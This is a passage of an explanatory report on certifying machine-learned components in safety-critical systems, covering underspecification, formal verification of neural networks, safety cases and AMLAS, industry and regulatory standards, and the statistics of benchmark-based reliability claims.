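Retraining a learned component can also change behaviour that developers didn't intend to change. Suppose the detector misses people in wheelchairs, and the developers add 5,000 images of them and retrain it. In conventional software, engineers use traceability to work out which functions a change can affect, and they concentrate their retesting there. Their repairs sometimes introduce new faults, but they know which functions to check. Retraining can alter every weight, so the new detector may recognise people in wheelchairs but be worse at spotting cyclists at dusk. Rerunning stored tests will show whether it still handles those cases. But the old version's failure-free driving was evidence about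 a different network, and that evidence is much harder to replace.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that networks with the same test score often behave differently in new conditions, which makes retraining a greater concern. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Since the score can't distinguish these models, which one the developers get is a matter of chance.

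The classifier that learned to recognise chest drains relied on a shortcut that worked on the test images, so retraining on similar data would probably produce the same shortcut. An underspecified training procedure, by contrast, could produce a good model with the same test score as a flawed one, but developers cannot count on getting it.

In their main image experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier at the time, on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights, among other things. The team also took BiT, a larger model already trained on another image collection, and fine-tuned 30 copies of it on ImageNet from the same starting point.

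They tested the copies on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on strongly corrupted versions of those photographs, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy, followed in brackets by the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
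| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The lower averages are the familiar effect of distribution shift. The figures in brackets show the effect of underspecification. The accuracy of the copies of ResNet-50 varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy one standard deviation above the average labelled about 22% of pixelated images correctly, and a copy one below, about 17%. Accuracy on ordinary images was almost no help in predicting which copies would do better on pixelated ones.

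In the same experiment, two copies of ResNet-50 trained separately had almost the same overall accuracy but gave different labels to 16% of ordinary photographs on average. On ObjectNet, they disagreed about half the time. For BiT, the figures were 6% and 25%. Fine-tuning from shared weights may therefore preserve more of a network's behaviour than training from scratch, but BiT is also more accurate, which alone leaves less room for disagreement.

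A medical experiment in the same paper is closer to a real certification problem. The team trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera that was not in the training data. The copies' accuracy varied more on the new camera than on the standard test, and this was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave about equally trustworthy probabilities of disease on the four familiar cameras, but one was clearly more trustworthy than the other on the new camera. A hospital with that camera could not have used the standard test to choose between them.

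Some results are less clear. The variation was small on images with changed brightness. In a test of ten skin-disease classifiers, most of the extra variation between skin types could have been chance, and only one type showed a more systematic difference (p = 0.03). Ordinary accuracy can still help developers choose between very different models, though it is little help in distinguishing two copies with the same score. BiT scored higher than ResNet-50 on every test in the table, and the paper cites other studies in which larger models with more training data improved on both ordinary and difficult images.

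These percentages come from old networks and should not be applied to current ones. But whatever the percentages, a test set without night-time images can't show whether two detectors with equal scores differ at night. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for every required behaviour that the standard test does not guarantee. To do this for the pedestrian detector, the carmaker would again need a list of required behaviours.

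### What a proof about a network can show

Formal verification can sometimes replace sampling with proof when a requirement can be written as mathematics. The engineer specifies a region of possible inputs and a condition on the output. A verification tool searches that region for an input that violates the condition. It finds one, proves that none exists, or stops without an answer.

A small network shows how a verification tool can prove a property by splitting it into cases. The network takes a number x, feeds x to one ReLU and −x to another, and adds the results. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. Each ReLU can output anything from 0 to 1, so a tool that bounds each one separately can only prove that the sum is at most 2. It therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x is zero or more, the second ReLU outputs 0 and the sum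 is at most 1. If x is negative, the first outputs 0 and the sum is again at most 1. Together, the two cases prove the property for all of the infinitely many inputs between −1 and 1.

Each extra ReLU can double the number of cases, so a practical tool has to avoid splitting most ReLUs into cases. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) extended the simplex method, a standard technique for solving systems of linear inequalities. Their program first ignores the rule that links each ReLU's input to its output, repairs violations as it finds them, and splits a ReLU into cases only if repeated repairs fail. They often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was enough to settle the rest.

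They applied it to ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original version looked up manoeuvres in a table of more than two gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks totalling less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and receives five numbers: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five options: doing nothing, or turning left or right, weakly or strongly.

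Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that such tests cannot rule out a wrong answer between the tested points. They wrote properties that should hold everywhere in a region. One is that if the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for doing nothing must always stay below a fixed threshold. On eight simpler trial questions, the best general-purpose solver answered three within four hours, while their solver, Reluplex, answered all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

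Engineers can specify these properties because the inputs are physical quantities. They can define "distant and much slower" as a range of distances and speeds, whereas no range of pixel values defines "contains a pedestrian".

### Which networks are within reach

Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. The 2025 edition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The following table shows some results for the 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN. It mainly works by calculating bounds on a network's output and splitting the problem wherever the bounds are too loose, as in the tiny example.

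| Network | Parameters | Questions | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Three tools answered every question about ACAS Xu within a limit of 116 seconds each. These questions once took up to several days or never finished. In 47 cases, the network violated the property, and an example showed the violation.

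A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, and the winner proved every property in the VGG-16 benchmark. The transformers, which use the same type of architecture as language models, are about 2,000 times smaller. These transformers label only about 60% of their test images correctly, and their designers had already cut them to two or three layers to make verification easier. The competition also has a benchmark on sentences, in which the tools verify a small classifier that receives a language model's numerical summary of each sentence, but not the language model itself.

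For image classifiers, the properties that can be proved are also narrow. A typical one is that the classifier still labels a particular photograph correctly when each pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range. The proof covers a huge number of slightly altered images, but not another photograph of the same street. A carmaker that proved this for 10,000 pictures of pedestrians would still have no guarantee that the classifier would recognize a pedestrian in a new picture.

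Even these small guarantees can be hard to obtain. Nobody proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, which classified between 82% and 96% of German test signs correctly. Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but this may reduce its accuracy. In another of the competition's benchmarks, a network trained to tolerate changes of 2/255 labelled 83.5% of its test photographs correctly, and the label was provably stable for 66.0%. For a network of the same design trained to tolerate changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

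Verification tools can also be wrong. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. ACT reported that all 200 transformer properties held, although the winner could prove only 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, which makes false proofs hard to detect. The organisers want tools to eventually produce proofs that other programs can check.

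Formal proofs about conventional code have been rare because experts needed years to write them by hand. A language model can now do much of this work, and it need not be trustworthy, because a small checking program rejects any invalid step. Neural-network verification has benefited less, since its tools already search for proofs automatically and are limited mostly by the number of cases they must check. AI can still help build those tools. Two researchers at Stony Brook University made Vibecheck in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, and it came a close second in the 2026 competition. But even a faster tool can't prove that a network recognizes pedestrians correctly, because there is no formal definition of a pedestrian to check it against.

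### Is conventional software held to a higher standard?

Defenders of learned components can fairly object that this comparison is too generous to conventional software. In Rushby's words, DO-178B is "about correctness, not safety", because the analysis of what could endanger the aircraft stops at the requirements. Suppose the engineers who wrote the spoiler rule forgot that wheels may slide on a flooded runway without spinning. The code would follow the rule exactly, pass all four tests and leave the spoilers closed when the pilot needed them. Structural coverage would not reveal the mistake, because the tests would still execute all the code.

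The objection is valid, but it also applies to learned components, since the carmaker can forget flooded roads when it collects images. However, an expert can read the spoiler rule and see that it ignores sliding wheels, whereas a similar omission in a detector may stay hidden until somebody tests for it.

Rule-based software may also be unable to do the job. The designers of ACAS Xu could choose between a working table and neural networks, and Katz and colleagues note that the networks sometimes outperformed the table because they respond smoothly between its entries. But no rule-based program detects pedestrians in camera images nearly as well as a trained network. Rejecting the network because it is hard to certify would leave the driver without its help. Whether that is safer depends on how often the network prevents a collision and how often it brakes unnecessarily, and a certification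 method designed for rules does not measure either.

The strongest complaint is that regulators rarely ask for measured reliability from conventional software. Rushby observes in *Scientific Certification* that process-based certification assumes that following the prescribed process achieves the safety goals, with no evidence linking the two. A carmaker might reasonably ask why its detector needs a measured failure rate when a flight computer does not.

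Learned components are harder to certify partly because there is less experience with them. Rushby thinks prescribed processes work well in fields that change slowly, where standards can incorporate lessons from earlier projects, and less well for new kinds of problem. Airliner software has a long and very good service record, which gives regulators some reason to trust the process behind it even if they can't say which steps matter most. Learned components have no comparable record in aviation, and retraining methods change quickly.

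Learned components are also harder to certify because nobody expects a trained network to be free of errors. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that aviation sets numerical failure limits for hardware, which wears out and breaks, but requires software developers to find and correct their mistakes. A network that recognises objects will still make some mistakes after its developers have done everything properly, so Pai expects regulators to require both a careful process and a numerical limit for learned components.

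Pai considers a network that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign. Pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, so losing the warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of one in 1,000 flight hours. After allowing for other causes and for the number of signs on a flight, Pai limits the learned component to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for missed signs. The component examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches and confirms a sign if the network detects it in enough of them.

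How accurate the network has to be depends heavily on whether its mistakes are independent. If one detection in 12 images were enough and misses were independent, the network could miss 49% of images and stay within the limit, since 0.49¹² is about 2 × 10⁻⁴. If the images were so similar that the network always missed either all 12 or none, it could miss only 0.02%. Successive images of a sign look much alike, so if the network misses the sign once, perhaps because of glare, it may well miss it 12 times in a row.

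## What evidence do standards and regulators accept instead?

When developers cannot measure a failure rate directly, standards bodies and regulators often ask for an assurance case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated environment. If the argument is about safety, engineers call it a safety case. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that standards and regulations already require safety cases in nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control.

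### A short safety case for the hospital

A safety case starts with a claim, such as the hospital's claim that sorting the queue with its classifier does not make patients with a collapsed lung wait dangerously long. The claim applies only in a stated context: this version of the software, adult patients, three scanner models, and a radiologist who eventually reads every image. If any of these changes, the hospital has to review the case.

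The argument breaks the claim into smaller ones that staff can support with evidence. Suppose the hospital has gathered the following:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Missing up to 5% of collapsed lungs is tolerable | A hazard analysis, which found that radiologists read unflagged images within four hours | Images may wait longer on a busy night |
| The test images resemble those of the patients the hospital needs to find | Records showing that none of the 200 patients had a chest drain | Next winter's patients may differ |
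| The classifier misses at most 5% of collapsed lungs | It missed six of 200 | The true miss rate could be as high as 5.8% |
| The classifier will keep meeting the requirement | A monthly check of a sample of cases | A small sample reveals only a large decline |

The test result is too weak to support the claim, so the hospital should either test more cases or show that a 5.8% miss rate would also be tolerable.

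A reviewer should also look for missing claims. This case omits the 144 false alarms in the acceptance test, although false alarms may delay the response to real ones.

### How AMLAS builds a case

The best-known method for writing such a case about a learned component is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) published it at the University of York, as guidance only, in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. It has six stages, each with a template for part of the argument. Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a network that detects stop signs for a self-driving car.

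In the first stage, engineers work out how well the detector must perform. They might start from the number of signs a careful human driver misses. If they allow one missed sign in 10,000 miles, and the car passes 50 stop signs every 1,000 miles, it may miss one sign in 500. Each sign appears in many video frames, so the engineers convert this into a requirement for single frames. In the paper's example, the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. It must also report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

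These limits make sense only in the context of the whole car. At ten frames a second, false reports in 1% of frames would mean 360 an hour, so the car's decision software has to wait for several detections before it brakes. The 95% figure is also ambiguous. If engineers calculate it over all frames together, a detector could pass if it missed one sign in 20 completely but detected the others in every frame.

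The second stage turns these requirements into measures that machine-learning developers use. The example requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog, glare and poor light, and when the sign is damaged or partly hidden. For a single type of sign, this measure is roughly the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of reported signs that are real) against recall (the share of real signs that the detector finds). A detector that never reported a false sign but could find only 90% of the real ones would score 0.90, so it would meet the new requirement but fail the original one. Paterson and colleagues say that developers must justify the threshold by showing that it satisfies the original requirements, and here a threshold of 0.90 would not be enough by itself.

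Next, developers have to show that their data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. In the example, the images come from Germany, but the car will drive in Britain, so staff have to remove signs that British roads do not have. The car will also use a different camera, which the developers defend on the grounds that it performs similarly and has the same resolution. The data must include images of every viable combination of six features, such as the amount of rain and the angle of glare, which makes up to 1,728 combinations. There are too few images of heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic ones.

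The fourth stage covers training. Developers log their choices, test the candidate networks on data reserved for this purpose, and choose the one that best balances missed signs against false reports.

In the fifth stage, verification, testers use images that had no influence on training. They include many difficult cases, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and low light. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but these cases are much rarer on the road, so testers would have to reweight the results to estimate the probability of failure on demand.

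The final stage is deployment. The car's computer may need a smaller version of the network that stores its weights less precisely, so engineers repeat the tests on that computer. They also monitor whether their assumptions still hold in use. Paterson and colleagues describe a team that found a new hazard this way in software for diagnosing prostate cancer. The software could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the team had to revise its hazard analysis.

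In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied the whole AMLAS method to an emergency brake for pedestrians that runs in a simulator. They believe they were the first to use AMLAS comprehensively without having designed it. They kept the operational design domain as small as possible, but the safety case was still large because AMLAS calls for 34 documents, data sets and other items. They also found that simulated images are a particularly weak source of examples without pedestrians. A simulator contains only the objects that somebody has modelled, and a real street has many more that a network could mistake for a person.

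### The general route through functional safety

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs. Its main general standard is IEC 61508, which sets the safety integrity levels. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it.

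The ISO/IEC report describes three ways to combine AI with safety functions. Engineers can use AI inside a safety function, put a conventional safety function around equipment that AI controls, or use AI to help develop a safety function. The report sorts AI technologies by how far they can meet existing standards, and their uses by how much they affect the system. If a component cannot meet existing standards directly, developers select the properties it must have, such as robustness, and derive acceptance criteria for them. ISO/IEC also warns against letting a model keep learning in service, since its behaviour gradually drifts from what engineers tested.

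TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains information but no requirements. The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series should add them, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Engineers will use the first part together with existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a notice from the German standards body DIN. *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (Belliardi, 2026) listed all three parts and a third edition of IEC 61508 as still in progress in May 2026. The consultancy Reynolds & Moore (2026) announced a webinar for 30 June that still relied on a draft.

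### A conventional safety function around a learned one

The most attractive way to avoid certifying a learned component is to make its mistakes harmless. For example, a factory might let a neural network control a robot arm but add a conventional limiter that cuts the power if the arm leaves its permitted area. Engineers can specify that area in coordinates and test the limiter like any other safety device, without understanding the network.

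This also saves much testing. Suppose the network moves the arm out of its area once in 100 hours, and the limiter fails to stop it one time in 1,000. If these failures are independent, the arm leaves its area once in 100,000 hours. Showing that rate for the whole system at 95% confidence would take about 300,000 hours of testing without a failure. Testing the two parts separately would take about 300 hours for the network and 2,995 simulated demands for the limiter, although the demands would have to resemble the movements the network makes in use.

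The arrangement works badly when the safety function has to recognise the same things as the learned component. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a self-parking car whose emergency brake acts only when a neural network detects an obstacle within a critical distance. If the network misses a pedestrian, the brake does nothing. A separate distance sensor that stopped the car for any solid object would help in a car park, where the car moves slowly and an unnecessary stop does little harm. On a motorway, the sensor would have to ignore bridges and roadside barriers, and a sudden stop could cause a crash.

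The safety function also needs a safe state to put the system in. A robot arm can be switched off and a parking car can stop, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying.

Developers sometimes add a monitor that checks the learned component for signs of failure. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) argues that such a monitor can support a safety case under the car industry's standards even if the network fails without warning, because the monitor detects the failure and puts the car into a safe state. This argument applies only to failures the monitor can detect. The emergency braking system that Borg and colleagues built checks for images unlike its training data, but a network can also miss a pedestrian in an image similar to that data.

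### Cars

The car industry's basic safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when low sun blinds a pedestrian detector's camera. As Borg and colleagues explain, developers first identify conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour and test the car in them. They then look for dangerous scenarios nobody had thought of, and estimate how likely the car is to meet others they have not found. If the remaining risk is too high, they have to change the system.

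ISO/PAS 8800, a specification from late 2024, adds guidance on AI. Engineers use it alongside both older standards, according to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how developers start with a safety argument and derive requirements for the AI system from hazard analysis, the expected inputs and weaknesses discovered in use. Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026) adds that developers need evidence that the system is well designed and that it behaves safely across a representative range of real conditions.

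UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centres on the safety case. It lists topics the developer must address and requires an independent assessment, but it does not set a pass mark for performance or a required number of test miles. Developers choose their own safety targets and defend them.

### Aviation

In aviation, the safety analysis of the whole aircraft still sets the limit on a system's failure rate, as in Pai's example of the "no entry" sign. The new guidance covers how developers show that a learned component is good enough.

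The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with guidance for applications in which machine learning assists a person. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) calls this EASA's first usable guidance. A second issue, in 2024, added systems that share tasks with a person. The guidance centers on learning assurance, a set of objectives for data, training and verification whose role for neural networks is roughly that of DO-178C for conventional software. Applicants should also quantify how well the network's test performance will carry over to new data. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on turning this guidance into formal specifications.

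The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been jointly writing ARP6983/ED-324. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) lists it, under an earlier number, as a process standard for developing and approving aeronautical products that use AI. If regulators accept it as a means of compliance, as they accept DO-178C, it will probably become the usual route to approval.

### Medical devices

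Medical regulators rely more on measured performance, partly because a few hundred or a few thousand images are enough to estimate an error rate of several per cent.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a regulation for software that, like the hospital's classifier, moves urgent medical images up a queue. The manufacturer must show in tests that the software sorts images effectively. The test set must also contain enough cases from important patient groups and types of imaging equipment to estimate performance for each, with confidence intervals.

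A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before significantly changing a device. A 2022 law allows it to submit a predetermined change control plan instead. FDA guidance recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer could, for example, retrain the classifier for a fourth scanner model without a new application, as long as the new version passes the agreed tests. The manufacturer still has to collect new evidence for each retrained version.

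NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* supplements AMLAS for England's health service. Developers of medical systems can therefore combine a measured error rate with a safety case that explains why the rate is tolerable.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the level of accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for instance through backups. If a system continues to learn in use, its developers must limit the risk that biased outputs influence its later training. The cybersecurity requirements include protection against manipulated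 training data and inputs designed to fool the model.

The article sets no minimum accuracy or maximum failure probability. The appropriate levels depend on the system's purpose and the state of the art. Harmonised European standards should eventually give providers more detail, but they are behind schedule.

That delay is one reason the EU postponed the rules. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 postpones Article 15 until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment, credit and critical infrastructure. For AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the article will apply from 2 August 2028. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the same dates. The dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the standards are unfinished.

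Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Vendors of medical classifiers will therefore need to know when retraining counts as a significant change. The Act leaves cars and civil aircraft to their own legislation, although the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes new rules for them.

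### Which of these are binding?

Most of these instruments are voluntary, although a contract or a national regulator can make a voluntary standard compulsory in practice.

| Instrument | Binding? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | No | Process, with performance thresholds that developers set |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No | No requirements, only a description of methods |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | No, and still a draft in mid-2026 | Process, alongside existing functional safety standards |
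| ISO 21448 | No | Process, with an estimate of the remaining risk |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No | Process, with evidence of performance across conditions |
| UL 4600 | No | A safety case, with targets that developers set |
| EASA's guidance | No | Process, with a figure for performance on new data |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | No | Process |
| FDA regulation on image triage | Yes | Measured performance, including for subgroups |
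| FDA guidance on change plans | No, but a manufacturer that uses an authorised plan must follow it | Agreed tests for each change |
| Article 15 of the AI Act | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | A stated level of accuracy, with measures for robustness |

None of the published instruments sets a single maximum failure probability for learned components. This is reasonable, since a missed warning on a taxiway and a missed pedestrian have very different consequences. But it leaves developers and assessors to choose the limit, and they can also choose a measure other than failure probability, such as mean average precision.

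### For and against relying on process

Regulators have little choice but to rely on process when the tolerable failure rate is too low to measure. A careful process can also find mistakes that further testing would miss, such as running an acceptance test on patients who already have chest drains.

Some engineers also think machine learning has too little discipline. Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, complains in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, that people put data into a system and cheer if it behaves nicely. Kindermann wants them to manage requirements and versions properly and to prove that the concept is valid.

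But a good process does not guarantee a good network, and Rushby's complaint about process-based certification applies to learned components too. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how to define precise safety measures for a network, how to justify requirements for its data, and how to monitor whether the evidence remains valid.

Safety cases also have a weakness, because the people who write them usually want the system approved. Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft, but in 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. An official review later found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and had missed the danger. Such a mistake may be harder to spot in a case with dozens of supporting documents.

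Process evidence is most convincing when it supports a measurement. A bound on the failure rate depends on assumptions about the test, and process records can show whether those assumptions hold. Checks on the data show whether the test cases match the operational profile, version control shows whether the tested network is the one in use, and checks on the labels show whether testers would notice a failure.

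When the target is modest, regulators can reasonably demand both. To show with 95% confidence that the self-driving car misses fewer than one stop sign in 500, its developers would need to test it on about 1,500 signs without a miss. At 50 signs per 1,000 miles, that is 30,000 miles, which a small test fleet could cover in a few months.

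## When does a benchmark score support a reliability claim?

A test on 1,500 stop signs can support a reliability claim if the signs come from the roads where the car will drive. A benchmark's tasks usually don't come from the setting where the system will be used. Its designers may have written them, taken them from exams or picked them because existing systems got them wrong. The score on such tasks can be far from the success rate in use.

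### Finding faults and estimating failure rates

Zhao distinguishes debug testing from acceptance testing. Debug testing is meant to find faults, so testers favour hard, varied or suspicious cases. Acceptance testing is meant to establish how often the system will fail in use, so testers need cases that represent that use. Zhao compares debug testing to driving lessons, where the instructor keeps returning to manoeuvres the learner finds difficult, and acceptance testing to the driving exam.

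Suppose the stop-sign detector misses 20% of signs in fog and 0.1% of all others, and one sign in 100 on the car's routes is in fog. It then misses 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.3%, of the signs it passes. A tester looking for faults might fill half the test set with foggy images, and the detector would miss about 10% of that set. The 10% is correct for that test set, but it is a poor estimate of how often the car will miss a sign on its routes.

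The foggy test set can still help estimate reliability. Among 1,000 signs drawn at random from the car's routes, only about ten would be in fog, which is too few to measure the miss rate in fog. With 500 foggy signs, the tester can measure that rate to within about 3.5 percentage points and then give it a weight of 1% in the overall estimate. Statisticians call this importance sampling. It works only if the tester knows how common fog is on the routes.

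According to Zhao, most benchmarks meant to challenge language models are closer to debug testing, because their tasks are difficult and hand-picked. The tasks are difficult because people use benchmarks mainly to compare models, and a task that every model solves doesn't help with that. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, Japan, the United States and the EU, tells evaluators to watch for "saturated" benchmarks, on which the best models' scores are too close to tell them apart. But most of the requests a system handles in use may be easy. A model that solves half of a very hard benchmark might sort invoices very reliably, or it might get one in ten wrong.

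Some benchmarks try to cover a representative range of tasks, but Zhao argues that the tasks must also occur in the right proportions. A benchmark can support a reliability claim if it comes with a definition of failure, a justified link between its tasks and the operational profile, and a calculation of the uncertainty.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Even without an operational profile, a score of 80% can describe how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, or estimate how well it would do on all questions like them. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026).

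The two differ in how uncertain they are. A language model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, and this randomness affects both measures. Generalized accuracy is also uncertain because the designers could have chosen other questions, some of them easier or harder for the model. If a benchmark has n questions and the model answers each of them K times, the variance of the two estimates is

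benchmark accuracy: W / (nK)

generalized accuracy: B / n + W / (nK)

W is the average variance between runs on the same question, and B is the variance of the model's chance of answering correctly across questions.

For example, suppose a model always answers 100 of a benchmark's 200 questions correctly and has a 60% chance of getting each of the others right. Its accuracy is then 80%, W is 0.12 and B is 0.04. The table shows the approximate 95% margins of error in percentage points.

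| Runs per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±4.8 | ±5.5 |
| 10 | ±1.5 | ±3.2 |
| 100 | ±0.5 | ±2.8 |

More runs can make the margin of error for benchmark accuracy as small as the evaluator likes, but the margin for generalized accuracy cannot fall below 2.8 points unless the evaluator adds questions.

Many evaluators run each question once and divide the standard deviation of the results by √n. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, explains that the resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy but wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy. It adds that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. One model is then better on these questions, but this may be because of which questions the designers chose.

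Generalized accuracy is more relevant to a reliability claim, since reliability concerns inputs the system has not yet processed. However, the calculation treats the questions as a random sample from a larger population, and benchmark designers rarely draw them that way. That population also consists of questions similar to those in the benchmark, so a narrow interval for graduate-level chemistry questions would not help a hospital that wants a model to summarise discharge letters.

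### The mixed model and what it found

Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, a method that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In words, each model has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between them. A simple version is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

Here p is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, a is the model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. The evaluator estimates a separate ability for each model but assumes that the difficulties follow a bell curve around zero. Statisticians call the abilities fixed effects and the difficulties random effects, hence the name "mixed".

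A model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty, 73% for a question with a difficulty of 1, and 50% for one with a difficulty of 2. Its generalized accuracy is its average chance of answering correctly over all difficulties. If the difficulties have a standard deviation of 2, its generalized accuracy is about 78%, ten points below its accuracy on a question of average difficulty, because hard questions lower the average more than easy ones raise it.

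Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in several languages). The method gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from plain averages, but with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as the bell curve. NIST notes that evaluators can check these assumptions to some extent, and that the checks can reveal problems with a benchmark.

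On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions had a higher estimated difficulty for the models than physics or biology questions. These estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned, which ranged from undergraduate to expert level. Either different things are hard for people and for language models, or the labels are poor even for people. In both cases, it would be rash to assume that a model that handles "expert" questions can be trusted with undergraduate ones.

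The method also separates steady failures from erratic ones. The models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, their answers to a repeated question were more consistent, but their accuracy varied more from one question to another. This pattern is better for users, because developers can look for the questions the model gets wrong and keep them away from it. Erratic failures are harder to avoid, and evaluators need repeated runs to detect them.

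### Reweighting by an operational profile

Zhao reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. Suppose that one user's work consists of 80% tasks like those in the first set and 20% like those in the second, while another user has the opposite mix. Their expected accuracies are

0.8 × 90.9% + 0.2 × 55.2% = 83.8%

0.2 × 90.9% + 0.8 × 55.2% = 62.3%

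This is a weighted average, the same calculation that produced the hospital classifier's different miss rates on different mixes of scanners. A leaderboard that weighted both sets equally would show 73%, about 11 points off for each user.

Larger test sets would not close this gap. With 500 questions in each set, the margin of error would be about 2 points for the first user and 3.5 for the second, much less than the 21 points between them. Finding out what users do would therefore be a better use of the next week than writing more questions. The mixes here are invented, and the study that produced the scores also used invented mixes rather than measuring actual use.

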